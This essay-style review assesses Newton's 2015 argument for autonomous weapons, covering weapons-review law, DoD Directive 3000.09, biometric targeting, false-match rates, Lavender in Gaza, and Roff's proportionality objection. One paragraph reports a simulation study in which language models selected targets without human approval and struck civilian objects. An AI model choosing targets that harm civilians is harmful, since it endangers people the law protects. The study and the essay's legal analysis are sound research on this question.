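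As a treaty obligation, Article 36 binds only parties to the Protocol, so it does not bind the United States. Schmitt and Thurnher say that most of the Protocol's rules on the conduct of attacks also reflect customary law, which applies to states outside the treaty. Article 36 is in a different part of the Protocol, and lawyers disagree about whether it is also customary law. The Red Cross has argued that every state needs to review its weapons regardless, because without a review it could not be sure of using them lawfully. The United States has reviewed its weapons under its own policy since the 1970s.

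### Directive 3000.09

American policy adds further checks for autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) is the current version of the 2012 directive that introduced the phrase "appropriate levels" of human judgment. It covers weapons from design and testing to use in combat. *LAWS Need Laws* (2025) points out that it does not always require a human operator.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the directive requires tests of hardware and software, training in the system's limits, and controls that trained operators can readily understand. The tests must show that the weapon works as intended in realistic conditions, against an enemy who takes countermeasures. These requirements are much more specific than Newton's phrase "fully vetted".

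Senior officials must also approve many autonomous weapons before formal development and again before deployment, and the department's lawyers take part at both stages. Some weapons are exempt, including human-supervised systems that defend ships or bases against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can waive most of the senior review if the military need is urgent. Breaking Defense quoted an official statement that no weapon had yet had to undergo the review. It noted that either no program had met the criteria or any that did had received a waiver, and that more recent statements were less clear. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI laws, describes a later provision from Congress on notification of waivers, which also covers legal reviews.

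The directive is a policy that the executive branch can rewrite. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and ordered annual reviews after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no new version had appeared publicly by early December.

### Weapons that change after approval

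Annual reviews of the directive may keep the policy current, but they do not solve the problem of a weapon that changes after its legal review. A single legal review suits an artillery shell because later shells of the same type behave like those examined. But a software update can change what an autonomous weapon recognizes as a target, and a weapon that keeps learning in the field may gradually become a different system from the one lawyers approved. In 2014, Anderson and colleagues had already listed machine learning as a possible cause of unpredictable effects.

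War makes prediction even harder. The ICRC argues that hacking, deception and unforeseen interactions with other weapons make autonomous systems inherently less reliable in armed conflict than in peacetime. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) adds that such a system may operate without communications, act faster than a commander can intervene and work alongside allied forces' systems. Reviewers cannot reproduce every combination of these conditions on a test range.

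An army can reduce the risk by switching off learning during missions and repeating the tests after important changes. The directive calls for new testing when machine learning alters how a system operates. But an army that updates its drones every few weeks cannot put each version through a review that takes months, so somebody has to decide which changes are large enough to require a new review. The review also depends on how the weapon is defined. CSIS recommends treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Otherwise lawyers might approve a drone without examining the separate software that picks its targets.

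### Whether the rules themselves need to change

Schmitt and Thurnher, who both taught at the US Naval War College, think existing law could control these weapons. They accept that this law would prohibit some conceivable designs and severely limit others. They consider the rest lawful in themselves, though soldiers could use them unlawfully. They therefore call a complete ban "insupportable as a matter of law, policy, and operational good sense". They also warn that a ban could rule out weapons that would do less harm to civilians than those now in use.

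Martin (2025) makes a similar forecast in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Proportionality*, published in the same journal as Newton's essay. He thinks a ban on developing or deploying the weapons is unlikely. But he argues that proportionality requires complex judgments about context, which would be difficult for AI-operated weapons to make reliably and predictably in some situations. Unlike Newton, he therefore wants to adjust the law of armed conflict itself so that it regulates the use of autonomous weapons as a method of warfare.

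The two articles disagree mainly about what to do without a ban. Schmitt and Thurnher are right that an attack with excessive expected harm is illegal whatever weapon carries it out. But that rule does not specify how well a commander must understand a weapon before using it, or how long a judgment made at activation remains valid. In the courtyard, a decision reasonable at noon might be wrong ten minutes later, after the commander postpones the crossing. Martin has the better case here because commanders need an answer before the attack, and a court may not give one until years later.

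Newton leaves room for such a change. Early in the essay he endorses the view that autonomous weapons could fit within a "modified understanding" of legal and ethical norms, but he never says what should be modified. One possible change is a limit on how long, and over how large an area, a weapon may keep attacking before a person must reassess the situation.

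## The three benefits Newton expected, and how later writers cite him

Newton spends only about two pages on the benefits and cites no data on how any weapon has performed. He presents the benefits as goals for researchers, so it would be unfair to fault him for lacking results in 2015. But each goal assumes a way that a weapon would protect civilians, and later wars have provided some evidence about those assumptions. Most of this evidence concerns weapons that people still control, so it applies only indirectly to autonomous ones.

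### Sharper distinction

Newton imagines a weapon that can kill a terrorist hiding among human shields without killing the shields, and another that sorts through the "signatures" of different weapons, finds who fired, and hits only that attacker. He adds that attackers might hold back if they knew the response would be immediate.

This combines two abilities, hitting what one aims at and aiming at the right person. Two American drone strikes in Kabul show that the first is possible without the second. In July 2022 missiles killed the al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahiri on a balcony, and US officials said nobody else died. In August 2021 a drone crew followed a white Toyota for about eight hours before killing ten people, including seven children and the car's driver, an aid worker named Zemari Ahmadi. The missile hit the car the crew had chosen, and an Air Force review blamed the mistake on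 confirmation bias and poor communication.

The second strike partly supports Newton, because it shows how badly people can judge even with hours to watch. Software might have been less likely to stick to the crew's first theory. But the crew misread ordinary errands and water containers as preparations for a bombing, and a machine would have had to interpret those scenes more accurately than they did. If the crew had entered the car as hostile, the machine would have started from the same mistake.

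*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that distinction mainly governs how people use weapons rather than the weapons themselves. If so, a better sensor does not improve distinction in every setting. For example, software that reliably recognizes tanks could help a great deal in open country but hardly at all against fighters in civilian clothes.

Many attack drones in the Ukraine war carry software that stays locked on a target during the last part of the flight, when jamming often cuts the pilot's signal. In a March 2025 study for CSIS, Kateryna Bondar reported that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. One or two drones could do a job that had taken eight or nine.

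Usually a pilot picks the target before the software takes over. Trumbull (2020), in *Autonomous Weapons*, would call such a drone semi-autonomous, because it can engage only targets a person has selected. The higher hit rate is a real gain, and fewer stray drones may mean fewer dead bystanders. But the hit rate does not measure how often the pilot chose the target correctly, and choosing correctly is the harder part of distinction.

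Tests of language models examine the choice of targets more directly. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, published in October 2025, Toby Drinkall ran 90 simulated crises in which three models chose targets without a person approving each one. All three selected some civilian objects. LLaMA 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. Much stronger models have since replaced these, and a general-purpose language model is not targeting software, so the results are a poor guide to what a purpose-built weapon would do in late 2026. Still, the gap between the two models means that an army's choice of software could greatly affect how many civilians it attacks. A proper test of Newton's claim would give the same cases to trained officers and compare the results.

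### Weapons that recognize individuals

Newton's second benefit, the most original of the three, is that autonomous weapons might deter leaders of armed groups from breaking the law. Such groups often commit atrocities in places where no court can reach them. Newton imagines a weapon that identifies a particular person from facial features, an eye scan or DNA, and keeps searching until it finds him. His example is Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted tens of thousands of children in Uganda and neighboring countries. Newton suggests that the Ugandan authorities could use such a weapon to find and target Kony even in the jungle.

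He is right about the problem. The *International Criminal Court case tracker*, an unofficial list updated in November 2026, counts 77 known defendants and only 15 convictions. It lists 33 as at large, though some may be dead or in national custody.

Kony's history raises doubts about the remedy. The court issued a warrant for him in 2005. In 2011 the United States sent about 100 special forces advisers to help African armies hunt him, and it ended the mission in 2017 without capturing him. The main difficulty was finding him, and face recognition helps only once a camera is close enough to see a face. DNA is even less practical, because a weapon would need a sample from the target, and anyone close enough to take one could usually attempt an arrest. American forces used DNA to identify Osama bin Laden in 2011 after they had killed him.

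In September 2025 the court held a hearing on the charges against Kony in his absence, its first such hearing for any suspect. On 6 November 2025 the judges confirmed 39 counts of war crimes and crimes against humanity. The Rome Statute does not allow a trial in the accused's absence, so the case cannot go to trial unless he is arrested or surrenders.

#### Identity and lawful targets

Even a perfect match would establish only who the man is. According to *Targeting people* (2019), a policy note from the British organization Article 36, the attacker must still do everything feasible to check that the law does not protect him.

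While Kony commands fighters in an armed conflict, an army may attack him because of that role. It may not attack him if he raises his hands in surrender or lies unconscious, although his face is the same. One of his commanders, Dominic Ongwen, whom the group had abducted as a child, surrendered in January 2015, the year Newton's essay appeared. A weapon searching for Ongwen's face that month would also have had to recognize that he was surrendering. The court convicted him of 61 crimes in 2021 and sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

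Newton also blurs the distinction between attacking a fighter and punishing a criminal when he writes that the machine "would not rest until a particular perpetrator was either immobilized or killed". "Perpetrator" is a word from criminal law. In war, a fighter is a lawful target because of his present role, whether or not he has committed a crime. Punishment is for past crimes, and the Geneva Conventions forbid executions without a judgment from a properly constituted court. By 2017 Kony's group had shrunk to perhaps a hundred fighters, and if the violence no longer amounted to an armed conflict, the rules for police would apply. Those allow officers to kill only when they must do so to protect life.

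Armies were already blurring this line with piloted drones. Phillips (2021), in *The Automation of Authority*, describes a shift toward wars against named individuals, where the file on a target resembles an arrest warrant. He cites an estimate that American forces collected biometric data on more than 1.1 million people in Afghanistan between 2004 and 2011, including roughly one in six men of fighting age. Haas and Fischer (2017), in *The evolution of targeted killing practices*, suggest that autonomous weapons may help extend targeted killing to new kinds of situations. Newton does not consider that a government able to hunt Kony this way could also hunt a journalist or an exiled opponent.

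#### False matches

A small error rate becomes serious when a machine examines a large population. Suppose a weapon compares the faces of 1.1 million people with one wanted man's photograph, and wrongly reports a match once in every 100,000 comparisons. It would pick out about eleven innocent people, even if the wanted man were in another country.

The errors would probably also be more common for some groups than for others. In 2019 the US standards agency NIST tested face-recognition software from many developers and found that false-match rates often differed by a factor of 10 to 100 between demographic groups. Rates were among the highest for people from East Africa, the region where Kony was born. Developers have since improved their software, but the error rate for the population under surveillance can still be much higher than the average. *Because We Take Our Values to War*, which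 examines the positions that states submitted to the UN in 2024, argues for making freedom from algorithmic bias part of the legal standard for these weapons. That goes further than Newton, who hopes that machines will be free of prejudice but proposes no test for it.

Newton's suggestion that the weapon might cancel an attack if an eye scan did not match is much safer than having it attack on a match. A person has already chosen the target for other reasons, and the scan can only stop the attack, so a missed match lets a fighter escape. If a match triggered the attack, an error could kill a stranger. The benefit would shrink if commanders relied on the scan and checked less carefully beforehand.

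#### Whether the threat would deter

A threat gives someone a reason to change his behavior only if changing it makes him safer. The commander of an armed group at war is a lawful target whether his men massacre villagers or treat them well. If the machine will pursue him either way, obeying the law doesn't make him safer. To create the incentive Newton wants, a government would have to promise to spare commanders who complied, and the commanders would have to believe it. Few governments would promise that to rebels they were trying to defeat.

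Research on killing leaders has produced mixed findings even about its military effect. Jenna Jordan examined 298 cases in a 2009 study and found that removing leaders often failed to destroy their organizations, especially older, larger and religious ones. Patrick Johnston found in 2012 that governments fighting insurgents did better after killing or capturing a leader. Neither examined whether the surviving commanders treated civilians better, which is the effect Newton predicts.

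The weapons could also weaken deterrence on the side that uses them. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* argues that the accountability gap reduces the law's power to prevent harm, because foreseeable injuries go unpunished. Newton wants militia leaders to fear personal consequences, but he would accept a system that lessens that fear among the officers hunting them.

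### Fighting in cities

The third benefit Newton expected is that autonomous weapons could strike insurgents in cities and spare everyone else. Armed groups increasingly fight from cities, where bombs kill many civilians and street fighting may endanger even more. He imagines "tailored" weapons that an army would activate only at certain times and in certain areas. He admits this seems "fanciful at present".

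A small weapon could do less damage than a bomb that brings down a building. A machine could also enter a room first and wait to see whether the people inside are armed, whereas a frightened soldier might shoot at once. This is perhaps the best reason to want such weapons. But it assumes that the machine can recognize an insurgent in a crowded city, and that the army will use its greater safety to be more patient rather than to attack more often.

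Israel's campaign in Gaza gives reason to doubt the second assumption. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published interviews with six intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that rated how likely people were to belong to an armed group. The officers said that it had marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war and that a sample check had found it about 90 percent accurate. Some said they spent around 20 seconds on each name, often confirming only that the person was male. They also said commanders accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill one junior fighter. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

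Lavender was a decision aid, not an autonomous weapon. The officers said a person approved each target, though sometimes with very little thought. If the 90 percent figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The army, not the software, decided how many bystanders it was willing to kill. An army that accepted 20 bystander deaths per fighter could set the same limit for a fully autonomous weapon.

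In August 2025 the same two outlets and the *Guardian* reported on a classified Israeli database of more than 47,000 named fighters. As of May 2025 it listed about 8,900 of them as dead or probably dead, while the Gaza health ministry had counted roughly 53,000 deaths in total. That would make named fighters about 17 percent of the dead. The military disputed the figures, and the real share may be higher because some dead fighters were not on the list. The figures do show that an army with advanced targeting technology can still kill civilians on a very large scale in a city. But they don't separate strikes that began with an AI recommendation from the rest, so they don't establish whether the software made matters better or worse.

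The drones used in the Ukrainian city of Kherson are closer to the small, precise weapons Newton had in mind. A UN commission of inquiry concluded in May 2025 that Russian forces had used short-range drones to hunt civilians in and around the city, killing almost 150 people since July 2024. It called the killings crimes against humanity. The pilots could see whom they were attacking on live video. An autonomous weapon that reliably avoided striking civilians might have prevented some of these deaths, which supports Newton's argument. But the army that buys a weapon also decides which targets it will avoid, and the Russian forces were using their drones' precision to target civilians.

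### Roff's objection

All three benefits concern how armies fight once a war has begun. At the same symposium, Roff (2015), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Jus Ad Bellum Proportionality*, asked whether a state may go to war at all if it plans to use these weapons. Her proportionality test compares the harms of the whole war with the good it can achieve. Following the philosopher Thomas Hurka, she counts every foreseeable harm but only benefits that belong to the just cause, such as repelling an invasion. For example, an economic slump caused by the war would count against it, but a boom would not count in its favor.

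Roff takes what should be the easiest case, a state that an aggressor threatens without justification and that can defend itself with machines alone. It would lose no soldiers, so a machine defense looks clearly proportionate. She replies that this treats the war as a game with one round. If the machines fail, people will have to fight in a second round, against an enemy whose attitude the first has changed. She therefore adds up benefits minus harms over every stage of the conflict:

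P = Σ [b(Tᵢ) − h(Tᵢ)]

Here b(Tᵢ) and h(Tᵢ) are the benefits and harms at stage i, and the war is proportionate only if P is at least zero. The formula does not supply these values, but it shows that a first stage with little harm can make later stages more harmful.

She expects two such harms. One is that the enemy will take the use of machines as a sign of contempt, which will make a settlement harder to reach. She points to reports that American drone strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia helped extremists recruit. She also cites research showing that 67 of 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 ended in a negotiated settlement, while about two-thirds of civil wars ended in surrender or destruction. The other harm is an arms race, which would make wars easier to start. She concludes, while admitting it is counterintuitive, that a state may have to risk its own people's lives before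 its defense can count as proportionate.

Roff calls these arguments "conjectural", and the first is fairly weak. Civil wars may be hard to settle because both sides want to rule the same country, whatever weapons they use. Bombing by human pilots also causes hatred, and she has no measure of how much more the machines would cause. In a related reply, Phillips argues that any military imbalance breeds resentment and that a state with a just cause need not give its enemy's feelings so much weight.

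Roff's arms-race argument is stronger. Phillips answers that war must remain a last resort, and that the states able to build these weapons are mostly stable democracies with plenty of oversight. The second claim was already doubtful in 2021, when Russia and China were investing heavily in military AI. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues support Roff in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024), arguing that replacing soldiers with machines reduces the attacker's casualties at the start of an offensive war, and therefore political opposition to it.

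Even so, an arms race is a poor reason to forbid one threatened state from defending itself, since its rivals may build the weapons anyway. It is a better reason for states to accept limits together. An arms race also matters for Newton's claim that lawful autonomous weapons could minimize "the human costs of conflict". If the weapons halved the civilian deaths in each war but led to three times as many wars of the same size, total civilian deaths would rise by half.

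Phillips raises a different problem, which concerns the rule that only a proper authority may take a country to war. He distinguishes weapons that a state sends into an existing war from weapons it deploys in peacetime and leaves to decide when to attack. With the second kind, neither the government nor its citizens could veto a war before it began. Newton's tireless hunting weapon could become one of these if Uganda launched it against Kony at home and it then followed him into a country where Uganda had no permission to fight.

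### Who cites the essay

Few known works cite Newton's essay. The clearest citation is in Hollis's *Setting the Stage* (2016), an article on legal reasoning by machines. In one footnote, Hollis lists sources that reach "divergent answers" on whether existing law can handle autonomous weapons. He cites Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* for the view that the weapons would break the law, and a 2013 paper by Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman for the view that existing law is preferable to a ban. He lists Newton's essay third and notes that it explores the "salutary effects" of autonomous systems.

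The description is accurate, but Hollis only lists the essay there, without assessing whether those effects are likely. He is interested in whether the law could bind autonomous systems directly, alongside the people who build and use them, much as a company can be liable alongside its directors. That would be one way to approach the accountability problem, which Newton passes over quickly.

Two bibliographies suggest that the essay did not become a standard reference. CNAS's *The Ethical Autonomy Project*, a long list from a Washington research institute with entries running to late 2015, has nothing under Newton's name. The LAWS & War Crimes Project's *Bibliography* (2019), compiled in Geneva, also omits him from its list of 55 works on regulation, although it includes Hollis, Crootof, and Schmitt and Thurnher. The Geneva list does not claim to be complete, and it also leaves out the papers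 by Roff and the Noones, so the omission is weak evidence about Newton in particular. Phillips replied to Roff's paper in detail but does not cite Newton, even where he discusses biometric targeting.

One likely reason is that Arkin and others had already made Newton's general case, mostly in more detail. His more original idea, deterring individual commanders through biometric weapons, takes up a single paragraph.

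Newton continued to write on the law of war and edited a 2018 collection of commentary on the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*. Under the manual, the law of war imposes obligations on people, not weapons. This position is in tension with his 2015 essay, in which the machine makes many of the judgments.
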